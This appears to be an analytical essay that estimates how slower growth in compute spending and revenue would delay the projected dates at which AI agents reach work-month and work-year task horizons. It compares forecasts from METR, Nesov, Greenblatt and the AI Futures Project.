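| Year | Revenue growth per year | Revenue doublings | Horizon doublings | Revenue doublings per horizon doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
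| 2024 | 3.1× | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.83 |
| 2025 | 4.7× | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.83 |
| 2026, to August | 7.5× | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.87 |

Revenue has multiplied by about 1.8 with each doubling of the horizon. The ratio is surprisingly steady, but three data points are too few to show that longer horizons caused the growth. New customers would have kept arriving for a while even if the models had stopped improving, and falling prices slowed revenue growth.

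If the ratio holds, revenue grows 1.8× each time horizons double. Compute spending at the two developers grows 3–4× a year, which is 1.4–1.5× per doubling while horizons double every 3.6 months. Revenue therefore grows faster than spending at the current pace, and the objection fails. If horizons went back to doubling every seven months, the same annual growth in spending would be 1.9–2.2× per doubling. Revenue would then fall behind, and the objection would hold.

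### How a slowdown would spread

In the equation *b* = *e* · *g* + *m*, horizon growth (*b*) depends on compute growth (*g*) through the factor *e*. The loop adds a second equation, in which compute growth depends on horizon growth. Suppose developers spend a fixed share of revenue on compute. Let *v* be the number of revenue doublings per horizon doubling and *p* the yearly doublings of computation per dollar. Then

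*g* = *v* · *b* + *p*

and substituting this into the first equation gives

*b* = ( *e* · *p* + *m* ) / ( 1 − *e* · *v* )

The denominator shows how strongly the loop amplifies a change. With Whitfill and colleagues' parameters, *e* is about 0.89. If *v* is 0.85, the denominator is about 0.25, so any lasting change in compute growth eventually has four times its direct effect.

Suppose higher interest rates take 0.2 doublings a year off compute growth, enough to lower it from 4× to 3.5×:

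| Stage | Loss of horizon growth, in doublings per year |
|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0.18 |
| After revenue responds once | 0.31 |
| After revenue responds twice | 0.41 |
| Eventually | 0.72 |

The same feedback would amplify a slowdown that began with the models. If researchers ran out of good ideas, horizons would grow more slowly. Revenue would then grow more slowly, and so would compute, which would slow the growth of horizons further.

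Only the first two or three stages would happen before the early 2030s, because new capacity takes a year or more to build. Investors might react sooner if they saw the slowdown coming. Large cash reserves and the continued spread of existing models would reduce the effect.

At the 2026 rate of horizon growth, *e* is about 1.84 and *e* · *v* is greater than one, so the equation has no stable solution. Growth would keep accelerating until it hit a limit outside the loop, such as the supply of chips, and a fall in growth would likewise lead to further falls. This probably means that *e* is temporarily high, but it suggests that investment is more sensitive to the pace of progress now than it was in 2024.

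### The case that spending will outrun returns

Anthropic has to pay for most of its compute whether or not it uses it, while most of its customers can leave when they like. In June, customers had contractually promised about $10.8 billion in revenue, according to Kahn, or around 2% of what Anthropic has committed to pay by the end of 2030. About 80% of revenue in the first half came from customers who pay by usage. In *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, Kedrosky (2026) considers this revenue directly exposed to falling token prices.

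Revenue growth has also slowed. Nolan reports that quarterly revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second, and that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors to expect its revenue growth rate to decline over time.

Cloud companies are also making long-term commitments. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Meta says its Muse models are very expensive to run, and it expects to make them profitable by improving their cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. If it falls short, Meta would have the hardware but no obvious way to pay for more.

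Investors can lose patience with heavy spending on compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that such spending had weakened demand for OpenAI's shares.

### The case that returns will keep up

Even after the slowdown, growth of 47% a quarter compounds to 4.7× a year, still faster than the growth in Anthropic's compute spending. The company attributed its operating loss mainly to expensive short-term compute, which it plans to replace with cheaper long-term capacity. The loss also included $2 billion of charges for an employee donation programme. Excluding those charges and pay in shares, the operating margin was 15%.

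Part of the slowdown may also be specific to Anthropic. Mowshowitz attributes it to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. If customers moved to a competitor, the industry's revenue didn't fall as a result. This would still support the first premise of the loop, since customers would have left when another company's models got better.

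There is little evidence of unused capacity so far. Axios found that even record capital expenditure was not buying enough compute to meet demand. When Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October, it blamed late deliveries from suppliers. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, but it has just raised its spending and so has an incentive to sound confident.

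Money looks sufficient for fast growth through 2027, and probably into 2028, but growth of 4× a year until 2030 would require revenue growth with no precedent at that size. If the four large technology companies invested 3% of world output in 2030, an extraordinary share for one industry, they would spend about $4.4 trillion. Their investment would still have grown only 1.57× a year from 2026. With computation per dollar improving 1.35× a year, the computing power they buy would grow 2.1× a year.

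Anthropic's revenue in 2027 will be an early test of whether investment can keep growing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that revenue will be about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continues, and at least $193 billion at any of the growth rates it measures from the prospectus. The $70.7 billion of obligations due by September would take up 86% of the lower figure and 37% of the higher one. Anthropic could cover the lower case from its reserves, but it would find it much harder to persuade lenders to finance the data centres it needs for 2029 and 2030.

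## Projected dates if compute growth slows

Funding and chip supplies look sufficient for fast compute growth through 2027, but are much less certain after that. If growth slowed in 2028 or 2030, the delay in projected dates would depend on how long agents' time horizons had become by then.

### The projection made in 2025

Whitfill and colleagues turned the proportional rule into dates with a single multiplication:

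future horizon growth = ( past horizon growth / past compute growth ) · future compute growth

The projection uses the past ratio from OpenAI alone, because OpenAI has the longest record of both quantities. For future compute, it uses OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that the amount of computation a dollar buys will keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute will keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until roughly 2028, then more slowly.

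| Milestone | Success rate | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| One-week horizon | 50% | 2 years |
| One-week horizon, with diminishing returns to compute | 50% | 7 years |
| One-month horizon | 50% | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month horizon | 80% | 7 years |

The delays grow with task length because a slowdown affects only the doublings that are still to come. If a model is close to a one-week horizon when compute growth slows, that milestone is delayed only a little, but a one-month horizon is two doublings further away. Delays are also longer at higher reliability, because a model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon and more doublings remain when the slowdown begins.

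In the table, going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour month takes 2.1 doublings and adds two years of delay, so each doubling takes almost a year longer than before. A doubling that took 7 months now takes about 19, so horizons grow at three eighths of their old rate. The 80% horizon is typically four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so it needs another 2 to 2.6 doublings to reach the same length. With almost a year of added delay each, these doublings raise the four-year delay to a little over six years, close to the paper's seven.

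Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, and its later dates have little support. OpenAI's forecast ends in 2030, so the last three years before the 2033 date depend entirely on the assumption that compute growth stays at its 2029–2030 rate. The paper includes a web tool that converts any other compute path, in FLOP or dollars, into time horizons.

### A rule for the delay

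Suppose horizons have been doubling every *D* months and stand at *H* when the slowdown begins. A longer milestone *M* is log₂( *M* / *H* ) doublings away. At the old pace, these would take *D* months each. If horizon growth falls to a fraction *r* of its former rate, they take *D* / *r* months each. The delay is the difference:

delay = ( 1/*r* − 1 ) · *D* · log₂( *M* / *H* )

If the horizon has already passed *M*, there is no delay.

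Under the proportional rule, *r* is new compute growth divided by old compute growth, both on a log scale. If growth falls from 4× a year to 2×, *r* is one half. If it falls to 1.4×, which is roughly what better chips alone would provide if spending stopped rising, *r* is one quarter.

*r* is higher if researchers make up for some of the missing compute. When Whitfill and colleagues include human researchers, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%, so *r* is 0.55 instead of 0.5. This lowers the factor 1/*r* − 1 from 1 to 0.82, which shortens the delay by about 18%. AI systems that added much more research labour would raise *r* further.

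The rule also applies to slowdowns with other causes. If the boost from reinforcement learning ended and the doubling time rose from 3.6 months back to 7 months, *r* would be 0.51.

Each doubling achieved before a slowdown is one that developers don't have to achieve at the slower pace. If *r* is one quarter, being a year ahead of the trend when the slowdown begins brings every later milestone forward by four years. Even a temporary boost before the slowdown can therefore have a large effect on dates in the 2030s.

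### Slowdowns beginning in 2028 and 2030

Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. Reaching a work-month (167 hours) would take 2.6 more doublings, and a work-year (2,000 hours) would take 6.2.

The result depends on which trend continues until the slowdown:

| Doubling time from December 2026 | Horizon at the start of 2028 | Horizon at the start of 2030 |
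|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 330 hours | 33,500 hours |
| 7 months | 98 hours | 1,050 hours |

If the time horizon doubles every seven months, for example, it will still be 4.35 doublings short of one work-year at the start of 2028. If growth then halves, each doubling takes 7 months longer, so the delay is 7 × 4.35, or about 30 months. If growth falls to a quarter, each doubling takes 21 months longer and the delay is about 91 months.

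The next table gives the date of each milestone at a 50% success rate, with the delay in months in brackets.

| Doubling time | Milestone | No slowdown | Half speed from 2028 | Quarter speed from 2028 | Half speed from 2030 | Quarter speed from 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Work-month | Sep 2027 | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
| 3.6 months | Work-year | Oct 2028 | Jul 2029 (9) | Feb 2031 (28) | no delay | no delay |
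| 7 months | Work-month | Jun 2028 | Nov 2028 (5) | Oct 2029 (16) | no delay | no delay |
| 7 months | Work-year | Jul 2030 | Jan 2033 (30) | Feb 2038 (91) | Jan 2031 (6) | Feb 2032 (19) |

Agents reach a one-month horizon before 2030 in every case, so a slowdown that begins in 2030 does not affect that date. Such a slowdown delays a one-work-year horizon only if the doubling time returns to seven months. A slowdown in 2028 has a much larger effect, and agents could then reach a one-work-year horizon at any time from mid-2029 to 2038.

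These dates are much earlier than those projected in 2025. METR's original extrapolation put the one-month horizon in mid-2029 and implied a 27-hour horizon around the start of 2028. Agents reached 27 hours more than a year before that, although on a different set of tasks. The one-week horizon, which the paper projected a slowdown would delay by two to seven years, is now two to four months away. The one-month horizon arrives more than three years before the paper's 2033 date, even if growth falls to a quarter in 2028.

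The paper's reasoning about delays could still be right, but its projected dates are outdated, mainly because horizons grew faster than the old trend before any slowdown began. That leaves fewer doublings for a slowdown to affect. The same reasoning now applies to work-years instead of work-months.

ErnestScribbler calculated that the 27-hour starting point could be off by a factor of 2.3. If the true horizon were that much shorter, agents would reach the work-month horizon four months later with a doubling time of 3.6 months and eight months later with a doubling time of seven. That would still be before 2030 without a slowdown, but if growth also fell from the seven-month trend to a quarter of that rate in 2028, the date would slip to August 2032. An error in the other direction comes from METR's human times, which exclude failed attempts. Including them raises horizons by 28–47%, which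 would bring the dates forward by up to four months.

The rule also treats every doubling as equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian found this to be roughly true of METR's tasks above 30 minutes, but no task in the suite is close to a work-year long. If doublings get easier at that length, as they must if an AI can eventually do anything a person can, the projected work-year dates are too late.

### Higher reliability

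If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, METR's latest 50% figure of 27 hours corresponds to about 5.4 hours at 80%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, so the same doubling times apply, and each milestone is 2.3 doublings further away at 80% than at 50%.

| Doubling time | Milestone at 80% | No slowdown | Half speed from 2028 | Quarter speed from 2028 | Half speed from 2030 | Quarter speed from 2030 |
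|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Work-month | May 2028 | Oct 2028 (5) | Aug 2029 (14) | no delay | no delay |
| 3.6 months | Work-year | Jun 2029 | Dec 2030 (18) | Nov 2033 (53) | no delay | no delay |
| 7 months | Work-month | Oct 2029 | Aug 2031 (22) | Mar 2035 (65) | no delay | no delay |
| 7 months | Work-year | Nov 2031 | Oct 2035 (47) | Jul 2043 (140) | Oct 2033 (23) | Jul 2037 (68) |

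With a doubling time of seven months, AI agents reach a time horizon of one work-month at 80% reliability only two months before 2030. If their starting horizon were slightly shorter, a slowdown in 2030 could delay that milestone. In the worst case, agents reach a horizon of one work-year in 2038 at 50% reliability and in 2043 at 80% reliability. With steady growth, those two milestones are only 16 months apart.

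AI agents may need many more doublings to succeed at real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. Naam's ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. From 12 minutes, an 80% horizon of one work-month is 9.7 doublings away. It would arrive in autumn 2029 with a doubling time of 3.6 months and in mid-2032 with a doubling time of seven months. If growth halved in 2030, the later date would move from mid-2032 to early 2035.

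Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. If so, even these dates are too early. But four months is a short period, and a success rate on real requests depends on what people ask for. If more than one request in five is impossible or too vague, no agent can reach 80% for tasks of any length. Naam discusses this problem in response to critics.

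The gap is plausible because METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and its own tasks are cleaner than most real work. The dates in the tables are therefore best read as dates for well-specified software tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from spring 2025, has the most explicit compute path of the other forecasts. Nesov followed the largest systems available for training a single model:

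| Year | Training system | Cost | Compute of one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips | | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2028 | if funding keeps growing | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 2030 | if funding keeps growing | $770 billion | |

The computing power of these systems grows 3.55× a year. Nesov considered the 2028 system borderline plausible, but thought the 2030 one probably couldn't be built unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Without that success, funding would stop rising at some point between 2027 and 2029, and compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.4× a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years, until about 2050.

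Nesov does not forecast time horizons, but the delay rule can convert the compute path into time-horizon delays. Compute growth of 1.4× instead of 3.55× gives an *r* of 0.27, close to the tables' quarter-speed columns. After funding stopped rising, each remaining doubling of the time horizon would take about 10 months longer on the fast trend and 19 months longer on the slow one.

Time horizons could grow even more slowly than that, because Nesov also expects developers to run out of natural text. Large models now typically use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which saves compute but requires more data. A 2028 training run might need 1,400 trillion tokens, while two developers had disclosed data sets of 36 and 40 trillion. Developers can repeat data several times, but with diminishing benefits. Each doubling of compute after 2028 would then lengthen horizons by less than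 before.

Commenters on the post question both the size and the timing of the slowdown. One calculates growth from chip supply instead of budgets, multiplying improvement per unit of chip area (1.2× a year in the long run) by growth in chip production (1.3×) to get 1.56×, for an *r* of 0.35. Part of the difference from the post's estimate is that chip makers might accept lower profits if demand weakened. Nesov answers that eliminating their margins would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

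In another reply, the author expects that if compute growth slows sharply by 2029, progress will become obviously slower only in 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn how to use much larger training runs and to exhaust the experiments that their existing chips allow. The author guesses that if developers froze both compute and hiring, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. That is a slower decline than in Whitfill and colleagues' equations, where the pace falls to 42% of its old level within a year. A two-year lag would make a large difference to the projected dates, because a compute slowdown in 2028 would then produce the delays in the tables' 2030 columns, most of which are zero.

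Some of Nesov's premises look weaker than they did in 2025. Nesov saw no public evidence that reinforcement learning was useful beyond a modest amount, but horizons have since kept growing quickly while developers scaled it up. Anthropic also trained most of its 2026 models with less than a fortieth of the compute that Nesov calculated for that year's largest system. The condition about commercial success is still unresolved. Revenue is now growing fast enough to pay for larger systems, but it would have to keep growing that fast at an unprecedented size.

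### Forecasts based on spare reinforcement learning compute

Ryan Greenblatt expected fast growth to last until reinforcement learning ran short of compute. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt guessed that OpenAI had used about as much compute on o3's reinforcement learning as on GPT-4's pretraining. With the chips they already had, developers could increase that about 30-fold.

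A 30-fold increase is about one and a half tenfold increases. Developers would have used up this room for growth by the end of 2025 if they had kept the pace between o1 and o3, which was a tenfold increase every four months. At one tenfold increase a year, it would have lasted until late 2026. After that, a slowdown in total compute would affect reinforcement learning directly.

By August 2025, ryan_greenblatt had concluded that this scale-up was producing somewhat faster progress but no very large jumps. Some arguments had suggested that time horizons might reach eight hours by then, but GPT-5 reached a little over two.

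A reply under *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* (2025) estimated that if the acceleration from reinforcement learning stopped soon, its lasting effect would be to bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year. By November 2026 the lead over that trend had passed a year. The post itself ignored compute and extended a four-month doubling time, which gave a time horizon of one work-month by the end of 2027. The latest trend gives September 2027, so the post's forecast has done better so far. That is not strong evidence against compute scarcity, because the forecast would fail only if compute ran short before the end of 2027.

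The early-2026 forecast that growth would return to seven-month doublings comes from another forum post, *METR Time Horizons*. If growth fully returned to that rate at the start of 2027, the dates would be close to those in the tables' seven-month rows. Agents would reach a work-month time horizon about nine months later than on the fast trend, and a work-year horizon 21 months later.

### The AI Futures Model

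The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts automation rather than a time horizon. Its model first aimed to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive, an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to fire all its human software engineers. The forecasters choose the time horizon such an AI would need, convert it into an amount of effective compute, and project when developers will reach it. Slower growth in training compute therefore directly delays the projected date.

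Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge two serious weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about how much faster than exponentially horizons should grow as effective compute rises, and the assumption chosen can change the predictions enormously. The August update therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on revenue.

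The choice of horizon would matter even more in a slowdown. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one and estimated a current doubling time of four months. The shorter horizon removes 1.6 doublings, which would take about six months at the current pace but 25 months at a quarter of it. The same update moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

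A one-year horizon at 80% is roughly the 80% work-year in the table above. Plain exponential growth at 3.6 months per doubling reaches it in June 2029, a year after Kokotajlo's median, probably because the model behind that median allows horizons to grow faster than exponentially. If compute growth slowed to half its rate in 2028, the plain trend would reach it in December 2030, or in November 2033 if growth slowed to a quarter.

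In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to push these dates back, before accounting for the effect of AI systems that do research.

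Thomas Kwa of METR published a simpler version of the model the same month. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes it as a forecast of when AI research and development will be almost fully automated.

METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the AI Futures forecasts considerably. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

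| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, matched to METR's estimate of the current acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of AI research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the automation of tasks at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extending staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

Only the last date falls after the start of 2028, so a compute slowdown that year could hardly affect the others. But the forecasts rely heavily on METR's report, from which the group takes its figure that AI is speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Before the report appeared, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave a speedup of that size by then less than a 4% chance. If the acceleration turns out smaller or temporary, automation could come after 2028. Slower compute growth would then delay it further, by a few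 months or several years depending on how many doublings remained.
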